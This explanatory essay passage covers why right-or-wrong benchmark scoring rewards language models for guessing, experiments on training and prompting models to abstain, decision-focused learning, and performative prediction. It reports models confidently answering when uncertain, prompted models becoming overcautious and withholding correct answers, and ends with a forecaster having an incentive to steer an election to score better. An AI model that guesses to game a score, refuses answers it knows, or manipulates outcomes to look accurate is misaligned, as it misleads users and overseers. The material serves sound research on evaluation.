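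This case depends on the facts being arbitrary. Spelling has patterns that a model can learn from examples, and language models rarely misspell words. Other errors come from a poor fit between the model and the task. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the prompt and the answer is 1.

A model could avoid errors altogether by answering every question with "I don't know" or by reciting passages from its error-free training data. In either case it would not match the distribution of text, so $\delta$ would be large and the theorem's bound would rule out very little. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, because the log loss penalises this kind of mismatch. The theorem therefore describes errors that result from imitating text well.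 It does not apply in the same way to a finished chatbot, since developers can use later training to move the model away from that distribution. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

### Why a right-or-wrong grade rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues' second claim is that chatbots still make things up, even though later training can teach them to abstain, because developers grade models in a way that discourages abstaining. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, as in an exam that takes no marks off for mistakes.

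Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $L$ points and abstaining scores 0. If the model's best answer is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected score of $p - L(1-p)$. Answering beats abstaining when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty, the threshold $t$ is 0, so the model should always guess. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The hospital uses the same rule to flag X-rays, with $L$ as the penalty for a false alarm and 1 as the penalty for a miss.

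OpenAI illustrates the problem with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. It describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and does not attempt those it is not confident about. The scores in the table are points per 100 questions, calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

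| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Score, $L=0$ | Score, $L=1$ | Score, $L=3$ | Score, $L=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 | −212 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 | −651 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model, but it is wrong almost three times as often. Even a small penalty for each wrong answer, anything above about 0.04, reverses the ranking. With a penalty of 1 or more, both scores are negative, so a program that printed "I don't know" 100 times would have beaten both models. With a penalty of 9, a model has to be right on more than 90% of the questions it attempts to score above zero.

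Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang also ran experiments on SimpleQA for the 2026 *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*. Their released code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, runs four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with different instructions about abstaining.

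A tester who penalises wrong answers can use a closed or an open rubric. Under a closed rubric, the tester does not tell the model the penalty. Under an open rubric, the question includes the scoring rule, for example that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is 60% sure should answer when the penalty is 1 and abstain when it is 3, so under a closed rubric even a perfectly calibrated model cannot work out which to do. An open rubric also lets a tester change the penalty and check whether the model's behaviour changes with it.

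Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored, and they doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help much. A model that never guesses would still score lower than one that always guesses on most of the leaderboards where developers compete.

### Objections to penalties

A penalty for wrong answers also changes what a benchmark measures. Two models that have learned the same facts can get different scores because one is more willing to guess, which is a problem for a tester who only wants to measure knowledge. For that reason, the research group Epoch AI removes the penalty when it runs *SimpleQA Verified*, Google's cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. It adds a short prompt to each question, telling the model that "This is a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty. This is an open rubric with $L = 0$. It seems a reasonable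 way to measure knowledge, since a model that guesses when invited to misleads nobody. It becomes harmful if developers train on scores like these and the model then guesses when a patient asks about a drug dose.

No single penalty suits every use, either. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an injured person who asks how long they have to file a claim. A friend who recently went through the same court might reasonably answer from memory, but a corporate lawyer with no experience of such cases should not. Open rubrics let the penalty vary, but ordinary users rarely attach a scoring rule to their questions, so somebody still has to choose a default penalty.

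A more basic difficulty is that the rule $p > t$ only helps a model that estimates $p$ well. A model that has absorbed a popular myth from its training data may give the myth a high probability of being true, and a penalty for guessing would not stop the model from repeating it.

It is also unclear how much of the problem grading explains. The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring, but not that developers' attention to leaderboards made today's models guess. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) offer some direct evidence on the incentive. In their early experiments, they trained three small and medium-sized open models on factual questions with one of two rewards. One gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, and the other penalised wrong answers. They then scored both versions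 on two question sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, with a penalty for mistakes.

The version trained with a penalty for wrong answers scored higher in all six comparisons. Qwen3-14B, the largest of the three models, scored 0.034 on TriviaQA, against −0.133 after right-or-wrong training, and −0.037 on NQ-Open, against −0.347. This is the effect that Kalai and colleagues describe, and it is unsurprising, since a model should do better on the kind of score it was trained for. But the penalty was a limited cure, because in five of the six cases the model trained with it still scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

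### Telling a model the penalty

Zong and colleagues tried to change models' behaviour using instructions instead of training. They told the models to give a confidence level with each answer and to follow a few principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. They also told them that a correct answer would score 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. Under this scoring, a model with probability $p$ of being correct does better on average by answering only when $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, or $p > 0.7$.

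They tested this on PopQA, a benchmark full of questions about obscure people and things. Whenever a model abstained, they made it guess, to check whether it had been right to abstain. The results for GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, were as follows.

| Instruction | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Share of its correct answers that it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 97% | 53% | 99% |
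| Say "I don't know" when uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 56% | 36% | 81% |

Simply inviting the model to abstain made it so cautious that it withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama-3-8B, an older open model, became even more cautious and answered only 0.2% of the questions. In further tests, Zong and colleagues found that telling models how abstaining would be scored most improved their choice of when to answer, while asking them for a confidence level kept them from abstaining indiscriminately.

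GPT-5 mini did not follow the payoffs exactly, though. If it had answered only when its chance of being right was above 70%, fewer than 30% of its answers would have been wrong, but 36% were. A simpler method, ranking the answers by the model's stated confidence and keeping the same number from the top, did slightly better, with 32% wrong. The full prompt did better than the simpler method on the other two models in the comparison.

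### Training models to abstain

Terven and colleagues then studied the training of Qwen3-14B in more detail. Each question in their main experiment states a confidence threshold $\tau$, and the score is $1-\tau$ for a correct answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". This is the penalty rule on a different scale, so answering still has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when $p > \tau$. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores $-0.85$.

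They compared two approaches. The first was reinforcement learning on this score, in four variants. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate checker, a modified copy of the same model, to estimate whether an answer was correct. The system showed the answer only if the estimate was above the threshold. All the training used TriviaQA. The tests used new questions from TriviaQA and questions from NQ-Open, with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement learning had not used.

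| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answered | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | 57% | 74% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 28% | 22% | 0.009 | 10% | 49% | −0.023 |
| Original model, filtered by its own adjusted confidence | 20% | 23% | 0.024 | 11% | 64% | −0.031 |
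| Trained checker | 31% | 15% | 0.042 | 10% | 43% | −0.012 |
| Never answering | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

The first row shows that stating the threshold was not enough for this model. It still answered most questions and scored much worse than if it had answered none. Reinforcement learning made it far more cautious, but seems to have taught it a general reluctance to answer, with little adjustment for the size of the penalty for mistakes. When Terven and colleagues raised the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions that the best variant answered fell by only 2 percentage points. It fell by about the same amount for another variant, which was trained with the same penalty whatever threshold the question stated.

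One possible reason is the way this kind of training compares responses. The computer samples eight responses to a question and compares the reward of each with the average reward of the others. Suppose four of the eight are correct, four are wrong and none is "I don't know". Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers all eight rewards by 0.20, so a correct response is 0.57 above the average of the other seven in both cases. The higher penalty for mistakes has an effect only if at least one of the eight responses is "I don't know", and a model that nearly always answers will rarely produce one.

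Terven and colleagues do not conclude that reinforcement learning cannot teach abstention. They used one model and a small training budget, and the differences between their four variants changed direction between training runs. They mention that a separate project, TruthRL, reported gains from a reward that distinguishes correct answers, abstentions and errors, using different data and a different way of checking answers.

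The checker was the clearest success, but it did not generalise well. At a threshold of 0.65, which allows up to 35% of the accepted answers to be wrong, 16% were wrong on TriviaQA and 46% on NQ-Open. The checker's probabilities were too high for kinds of questions it had not been trained on, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to recognise unfamiliar questions.

The grading was also unreliable. A program marked an answer correct only if it matched a stored answer after minor tidying. With help from ChatGPT, one person reviewed 62 responses that the program had marked wrong and judged 40 to be right. Terven and colleagues had not picked these responses as a representative sample, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the program made such mistakes. Correcting these mistakes barely changed the checker's advantage on TriviaQA. But the same matching rule determined the rewards and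 the checker's training labels, so some training must have penalised correct answers.

### How often the newest models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It contains factual questions about fields such as law, health and software engineering, and gives each model a net score from −100 to 100. A wrong answer cancels out a right one and abstaining scores 0, so in effect the penalty is 1. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 on an earlier set of questions. The leader on the current version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 67 at its highest effort setting. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the change of questions cannot explain the rise.

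Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67 implies that it answers about 12% wrongly and abstains or gives a partial answer on about 9%. When it does not have the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Artificial Analysis calls this proportion the hallucination rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, the rate for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, was 50%, because it tended to answer even when uncertain.

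Other developers' models behave very differently. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, called Carbon and Argon, have hallucination rates of about 4%, the lowest on the list. This counts against the strongest reading of the argument about grading, since right-or-wrong leaderboards evidently haven't forced every leading developer to build a model that guesses. The next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards. OpenAI points out that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to judge whether it has learned enough. A low hallucination rate therefore doesn't indicate wide knowledge, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score because it answers so many questions correctly.

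Scoring has started to change in the way Kalai and colleagues recommended. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists AA-Omniscience as one of the nine tests behind the firm's general ranking of models, so wrong answers lower a model's overall score. The effect is modest. Claude Opus 5 was the firm's top-ranked model despite a hallucination rate of 50%, and with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model still gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above one half. With a penalty of 9, the same answers from Claude Fable 5.2 would score about −29, although a model told of such a penalty in advance might answer fewer questions.

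## When does a more accurate prediction lead to a worse decision?

A more accurate prediction can lead to a worse decision when the best options are nearly equal, because a small error may then change which one looks best. Suppose a driver wants the faster of two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes and road B takes 9, but the driver has only a program's forecast for B. A forecast of 10.5 minutes is off by 1.5 and makes the driver wrongly choose A. A forecast of 5 minutes is off by 4, but the driver correctly chooses B. The first forecast has a much lower squared loss, 2.25 against 16, even though it leads to the worse decision.

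In an approach called predict-then-optimise, a model first forecasts the unknown numbers. A solver, a program for optimisation problems, then finds the decision that would be best if the forecasts were correct. Developers usually train the model to keep its errors small, without considering how those errors will affect the decision. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three routes that take 10, 12 and 30 minutes. Forecasting 25 minutes for the slowest route doesn't change the driver's choice, but forecasting 15 minutes for the fastest, which is also an error of 5 minutes, makes the driver take the 12-minute route instead.

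### Regret as a loss

Regret is the extra cost of a decision compared with the best decision under the true facts. The forecast of 10.5 has a regret of 10 − 9 = 1, and the forecast of 5 has a regret of 0. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, turned regret into a loss for judging forecasts. Let $c$ be the list of true costs, $\hat{c}$ the forecast of that list, and $S$ the set of permitted decisions. Then

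$$w^*(\hat{c}) = \arg\min_{w \in S}\, \hat{c}^\top w, \qquad \ell(\hat{c}, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat{c}) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

Here $w^*(\hat{c})$ is the decision the solver returns for the forecast. In the two-road example, $w$ is (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so $c^\top w$ is the true cost of the road taken. Decision-focused learning trains a model on this decision loss or a substitute for it.

Accuracy still offers some protection. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on the subject, proves that

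$$\ell(\hat{c}, c) \le (c - \hat{c})^\top \big(w^*(\hat{c}) - w^*(c)\big)$$

For the forecast of 10.5, the right-hand side is 1.5 and the regret is 1. The roads' real costs differ by 1, so a driver who knows A's cost will choose correctly if the forecast for B is off by less than 1. When the errors are larger than that, a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision than a less accurate one.

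### Why gradient descent cannot follow regret

If the forecast for B falls from 10.5 to 10.4, the driver still takes A and the regret is still 1. The regret drops to 0 only when the forecast passes 10, and it stays at 0 if the forecast falls further. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent can't improve the forecast. Liu shows that averaging the loss over many possible true costs doesn't remove the problem, because the decision still changes only at certain forecasts. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that the zero-one loss is a special case of their decision loss, so this is the same difficulty that stops developers from training classifiers directly on the number of errors.

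Their remedy is a surrogate loss called SPO+, short for "smart predict, then optimise":

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat{c}, c) = \max_{w \in S}\,(c - 2\hat{c})^\top w \;+\; 2\hat{c}^\top w^*(c) \;-\; c^\top w^*(c)$$

If the model forecasts $a$ for road A and $b$ for road B, the formula reduces to

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}} = \max\big(0,\; 1 + 2(b - a)\big)$$

With $a = 10$, the loss falls steadily from 2 at $b = 10.5$ to 0 at $b = 9.5$. It is never lower than the regret, and reducing it moves the prediction towards the right decision. It stays above zero until slightly past the point where the decision becomes correct, which leaves a margin for error.

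The slope moves both forecasts by the same amount, in opposite directions. Suppose training starts at $a = 10$ and $b = 10.5$ and can move them freely, in steps of 0.1 times the slope. The forecasts become 10.2 and 10.3, then 10.4 and 10.1, then 10.6 and 9.9. The loss is then zero, so training stops. The driver takes the right road, but the forecast for A, which was exactly right at the start, is now 0.6 too high.

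Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ is consistent with regret if the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their average and the average costs have a single best decision. Without these conditions, consistency can fail. In one of their examples, a forecast with the lowest possible expected SPO+ loss leads to choosing an option with an average cost of 0, although another option has an average cost of −1.

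SPO+ also takes a lot of computing, because the solver has to run again for each training example. Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, run the solver only occasionally. Between runs, they reuse its estimates of how much loosening each constraint would improve the result. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, train without the solver. Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number leaves the decision unchanged, so their model needs to learn only the relative sizes of the costs. They also give more weight to examples with large true costs, where a wrong decision does more damage.

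### Which part of the error matters

Regret does have a useful slope when the decision can shift gradually. Suppose a firm splits one tonne of freight between two roads, sending $z_1$ by the first and $z_2$ by the second, and congestion adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(z_1^2 + z_2^2)$ to the cost. A small change in the forecasts now moves a little freight from one road to the other. For problems of this kind, Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, prove that the gradient of the regret $\mathcal{R}$ is

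$$\nabla_{\hat{c}}\, \mathcal{R} = P\,(\hat{c} - c)$$

Up to a constant factor, the gradient of the squared error is $\hat{c} - c$. The matrix $P$ removes the part of the error that cannot change the decision and rescales the rest according to the curvature of the cost function.

In the freight example, $P$ subtracts the average error from each forecast's error. If the forecasts are too high by 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.2, which leaves 0.1 and −0.1. Training should therefore lower the first forecast and raise the second, even though both are too high. If both forecasts are too high by 0.2, the gradient is zero. The two roads together must carry the whole tonne, so an equal error on both does not change the split.

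The theorem applies only when the objective function curves in every direction and small changes in the forecast don't alter which constraints are binding. The choice between roads A and B doesn't meet the first condition. For such problems, Lee and colleagues add a small artificial curvature. Their method can also put back some of the error that the formula removes, because the signal left after removing it may be too weak to train on. The method's results on route-finding problems are therefore little evidence of how well the exact formula would work alone.

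### When the model cannot fit the truth

Whether to train a model on decisions or on accuracy depends largely on whether it can represent the real relationship. Suppose road A always takes 15 minutes, the time on road B rises ever more steeply with traffic, and the forecasting model can only fit a straight line.

| Traffic level $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time on B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 19 | 26 |
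| Most accurate line, $8 + 4x$ | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Lower line, $6 + 4x$ | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 |

The most accurate line has an average squared error of 2.8, but at traffic level 2 it leads the driver to take A, which wastes a minute. The lower line has an average squared error of 6.8 and leads to the right road at every level. A model that could fit the curve $10 + x^2$ would avoid this trade-off, since its predictions would have no error and cause no regret.

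Liu's tutorial also explains that training on decisions can do better when the family of models doesn't contain the true relationship, but that when it does, a model trained on accuracy can learn faster, because regret ignores much of the information in the data. On a day when B takes 19 minutes, forecasts of 16 and 60 both have zero regret, so that day teaches the model little about how traffic affects travel time. Wan and Liu cite a 2022 result by Hu and colleagues that training with squared loss can learn faster when the family contains the true relationship, and take it to mean that decision-focused training is mainly useful when the model is wrong. Liu applies similar reasoning to collecting data. More journeys at traffic level 4 would improve the forecasts there, but the decision is already clear, so the driver would learn more about which route to take from journeys near level 2.

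Lee and colleagues' benchmark fits this pattern. They trained linear models to forecast the costs of 40 road segments on a grid, then used a solver to find the cheapest path from one corner to the other. The true costs followed a polynomial whose degree set how far they departed from a straight line. The table gives the total regret as a percentage of the lowest possible cost, averaged over five runs.

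| Degree of the polynomial | Squared error | SPO+ | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 4 | 1.97% | 0.76% | 0.77% |
| 6 | 6.56% | 2.28% | 2.14% |
| 8 | 15.43% | 4.40% | 4.25% |

The choice of loss hardly mattered at degree 2, but at degree 8 training on decisions cut the regret by more than two-thirds. The difference between the two decision-focused methods was small compared with the variation between runs. Training with SPO+ took over 40 seconds on average, against less than 10 for squared error.

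These gains depended on the decision staying the same. When Lee and colleagues moved the start and destination to different corners after training, the decision-focused models got much worse, and the model trained on squared error was affected least. It had learned to forecast every segment, while the others had mainly learned to forecast those that mattered for the original journey. But the squared-error model was less robust in a second problem, choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit, where lowering the limit hurt it more than changing the journey had.

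The advantage was much less certain on real share prices. Lee and colleagues used forecasts of returns to choose among shares in large US companies from 2010 to 2024. Their method had a normalised regret of 85%, compared with 91% for squared error, but its results varied by about 7 percentage points between runs.

A wrong model also undermines the usual rule of acting when a predicted probability exceeds a threshold. One US guideline recommends considering preventive medication when a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) examines the highest regret that such rules could cause across the possible true risks. That regret is zero with a correct model, the right threshold and unlimited data. With a wrong model, the threshold that would be right for true probabilities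 may not be the best, and moving it can reduce that regret.

They also found that more data can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a group's true risk is 2%, but the model is too simple and its estimate settles at 1.5% as the data grow. With unlimited data, doctors following the 1.66% threshold would always make the wrong choice for this group. With a small sample, the estimate would vary by chance and sometimes rise above the threshold, so the doctors would sometimes make the right choice.

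### Ordering stock

A perfect forecast of each road's average cost would be enough to choose between the two roads, because the expected cost of taking a road depends only on that average. A perfect forecast of average demand isn't enough for ordering stock in the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many people will want one, because running short and having stock left over cost different amounts.

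In the umbrella shop example, demand on five days was 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12. Suppose the 9-to-1 charges are now real costs, so the shop loses 9 for each missed sale and 1 for each unsold umbrella. By the earlier calculation, ordering the mean of 4 every day costs 16 a day on average. Ordering 12, the 90th percentile, costs 8 a day, so it is the better decision even though 12 is a very poor forecast of demand on a typical day.

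The shop can avoid choosing between a good forecast and a good order by keeping the whole distribution of demand. Elmachtoub and Grigas describe an approach to this that Bertsimas and Kallus proposed in 2014, in work on prescriptive analytics, the use of data to recommend decisions. A model gives each past day a weight according to how closely it resembles today. The solver then finds the decision that would have cost least on those days:

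$$\hat{w}(x) = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{i} \alpha_i(x)\, C(w, y_i)$$

Here $x$ describes today's conditions, $y_i$ is the demand on past day $i$, $\alpha_i(x)$ is that day's weight, and $C$ is the cost of ordering $w$ when demand is $y_i$. Suppose the day with 12 umbrella sales was the only wet one. On a dry day, the model might weight the four quiet days equally and ignore the wet one. Ordering 3 would then cost 1 on average, compared with 2.5 for ordering 2, so the shop should order 3.

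This approach keeps learning separate from choosing, which the X-ray experiments supported, so the shop can change its charges without retraining the model. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that its decisions differ from those of ordinary predict-then-optimise only when the cost is not linear in the unknown quantity. For the two roads, using the weighted average of past costs would lead to the same choice.

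For one product, a single well-chosen number, such as the 90th percentile, can replace the whole distribution of demand, but this doesn't always work for several products. Liu's tutorial cites a study that found cases in which no single forecast of each product's demand would lead to the best set of orders.

### Rare but large regrets

Average regret can be low even when a few decisions turn out very badly. Mandi and colleagues compare a road that always takes 30 minutes with one that takes 20 minutes on nine days in ten and 60 on the tenth, for instance because of a railway crossing. The second road averages 24 minutes, so it is better for someone who cares only about the average. But on the bad day, choosing it leads to a regret of 30 minutes, which an ambulance service might find unacceptable, while the regret of taking the first road is never more than 10 minutes.

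To reduce such mistakes, Mandi and colleagues train models on the average regret in the worst 10% of cases. This measure is a form of conditional value at risk, a quantity widely used in finance. Their method gives each training example a weight of

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ell_i - \eta)}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the example's SPO+ loss, $\eta$ is a threshold near the 90th percentile of the losses, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the weight rises around it. Examples with losses well above the threshold have weights near 1, and those well below it have much smaller weights.

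They tested the method on simulated problems. Some had ordinary costs, and in others a few roads or items were usually attractive but occasionally very bad. The table gives the average regret in the worst 10% of cases.

| Problem | Squared error | SPO+ | SPO+ with the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest path, ordinary costs | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Cheapest path, occasional extremes | 5.36 | 11.04 | 4.99 |
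| Packing items, ordinary values | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Packing items, occasional extremes | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.18 |

When some costs were extreme, plain SPO+ caused about twice as much regret in the worst cases as squared error. Mandi and colleagues attribute this to SPO+ weighting all examples equally, but squared error does that too, so equal weighting can't fully explain the difference. The extremes may have skewed the distribution of costs, breaking the symmetry condition under which SPO+ is consistent with regret. The new weights fixed the problem, although in the path task the improvement over squared error was smaller than the variation between runs.

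A decision that avoids large regrets can still lead to bad outcomes. In another of Mandi and colleagues' examples, one road always takes 30 minutes. The second takes 40 minutes on nine days in ten and 5 on the tenth, when a fast tunnel is open. The first road is quicker on average and never takes as long as 40 minutes. But a driver who takes it misses a saving of 25 minutes when the tunnel is open, while the regret of taking the second road is never more than 10. Minimising the worst regret therefore means taking the road that is slower on 90% of days. Few commuters would choose that road, so developers need to decide whether to limit regret or bad outcomes.

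### Distributing medicines in Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone's national health system has used decision-focused training. The country provides free medicines to pregnant women and children under five, and delivers them to health facilities once a quarter. Officials estimated that about 42% of facilities' requests went unmet, and some facilities ran out while others had more than they could use.

*Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (Chung, Rostami and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to train a model on the loss from allocation decisions by reweighting the training data. The weights come from a Taylor expansion, which approximates that loss by its slopes. The method doesn't run gradient descent through a solver, so it works with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine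 Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when the government used a system of this kind. The system forecasts demand for each product at each facility, giving extra weight in training to facilities that are likely to run short. A solver then divides the national stock to minimise expected unmet demand.

The government first used the system in the second quarter of 2023, in five randomly selected districts out of the country's 16. Chung and colleagues estimate that patients in those districts received 19% more of the allocated medicines than they would have otherwise. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 34%, and other methods of analysis gave estimates between 15% and 27%. The government then extended the system to the whole country, for a server cost of $30 a month.

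The estimate compares the whole system with the old procedure, in which staff used a spreadsheet and often changed its results by hand. Better forecasts, a solver that allocated stock directly to facilities, and decision-focused training may all have contributed to the estimated effect. Chung and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on historical data, but the field trial did not test decision-focused training separately.

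Chung and colleagues couldn't measure unmet demand, because facilities don't record the patients they turn away. They measured consumption instead, assuming that facilities don't give medicines to people who don't need them. They rejected the number of facilities running out of stock as an objective, because a solver could keep that number low by sending nothing to a few busy facilities and filling the shelves everywhere else. Consumption is also a flawed measure, because it depends partly on what each facility received, so one quarter's decisions affect the data the model learns from in the next.

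### What the forecasts mean

The decision loss is not strictly proper, because the true costs minimise it but so do many false ones. For the two roads, forecasts of 10 and 9, of 1,000 and 900, and of 10 and 5 all lead the driver to take B, with zero regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas give an example with 20 observations of two roads whose costs depend on a single feature. The straight lines with the lowest squared error followed the data closely but crossed in the wrong place, so they led to wrong choices. Another pair of lines fitted the data very poorly but led to no wrong choices. Any pair that crossed between 0.8 and 0.9 on the feature's scale and gave the correct cheaper road on each side would have done equally well.

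A record of good decisions is therefore no evidence that the forecasts behind them are accurate. If the program forecasts 5 for road B, the driver should take B but should not plan the day around that figure. Likewise, someone deciding how much stock to buy should not rely on forecasts made for dividing up a fixed stock.

The weighted X-ray networks also produced distorted numbers, but a formula could convert an output of 84% back into a risk of 5%. Forecasts trained on regret alone can't be corrected this way, because many different true costs lead to the same decision. SPO+ avoids this problem under ideal conditions. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that only the true average costs minimise the expected SPO+ loss when their conditions for consistency hold and the model can represent any relationship. But squared error would lead to the same forecasts in that case, so there would be little reason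 to train on decisions.

Decision-focused training is most useful when the model cannot capture the true relationship in the data, but it may then make predictions less accurate to improve the decisions. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining the decision loss with squared error to keep the forecasts closer to the data. Developers could also train a separate model for people who need to know the costs. Without a measure like these, the outputs are numbers for guiding a solver's choices, and people shouldn't interpret them as the system's beliefs about the world.

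## What happens when a prediction changes the outcome it predicts?

If a program forecasts a quick journey on road B, telling one driver hardly changes the traffic, but telling thousands leads them to fill the road and make the journey slow. Performativity is the influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. The traffic forecast is self-negating, because people's reactions make it less true. Other predictions are self-fulfilling. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it.

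The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose voters like to back a winner. A candidate has a 20% chance of winning if the leading forecaster announces a probability of 0, and an 80% chance if the forecaster announces 1. If the chance changes smoothly in between, it starts above the announced figure and ends below it, so the two must be equal at some point. That forecast, which mathematicians call a fixed point, is honest because it states the candidate's chance after voters have heard it.

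### Stable and optimal models

Machine learning usually assumes that a model has no effect on the data it meets. Perdomo and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2020. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when developers deploy the model, meaning that they put it into use. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data that it brings about:

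$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$$

A model can be "best" in two ways:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$$

A model is stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that results from its use. It is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. The two are the same if predictions don't affect the data.

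Developers can check stability by collecting data while the model is in use, training a new model on those data and seeing whether it does better on them. Optimality is much harder to check, because nobody has seen the data that other models would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since a stable model looks best on the data collected while it is in use, even when a better model exists.

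### Why the honest forecast can score worst

Suppose that a forecast $f$ makes the candidate's chance of winning $p = 0.2 + 0.6f$. The honest fixed point is 0.5, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The expected squared error of any forecast is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.2f(1-f)$$

The middle expression splits the error into two parts. One comes from announcing the wrong probability, and the other from the uncertainty of the election itself.

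| Forecast $f$ | Actual chance $p$ | Error from a wrong probability | Error from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the highest expected error of any forecast. Forecasting 0 or 1 misstates the chance by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the expected error, but it also makes the election more predictable, which subtracts 0.09, for a net reduction of 0.05. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to steer the election toward either result, without preferring one.

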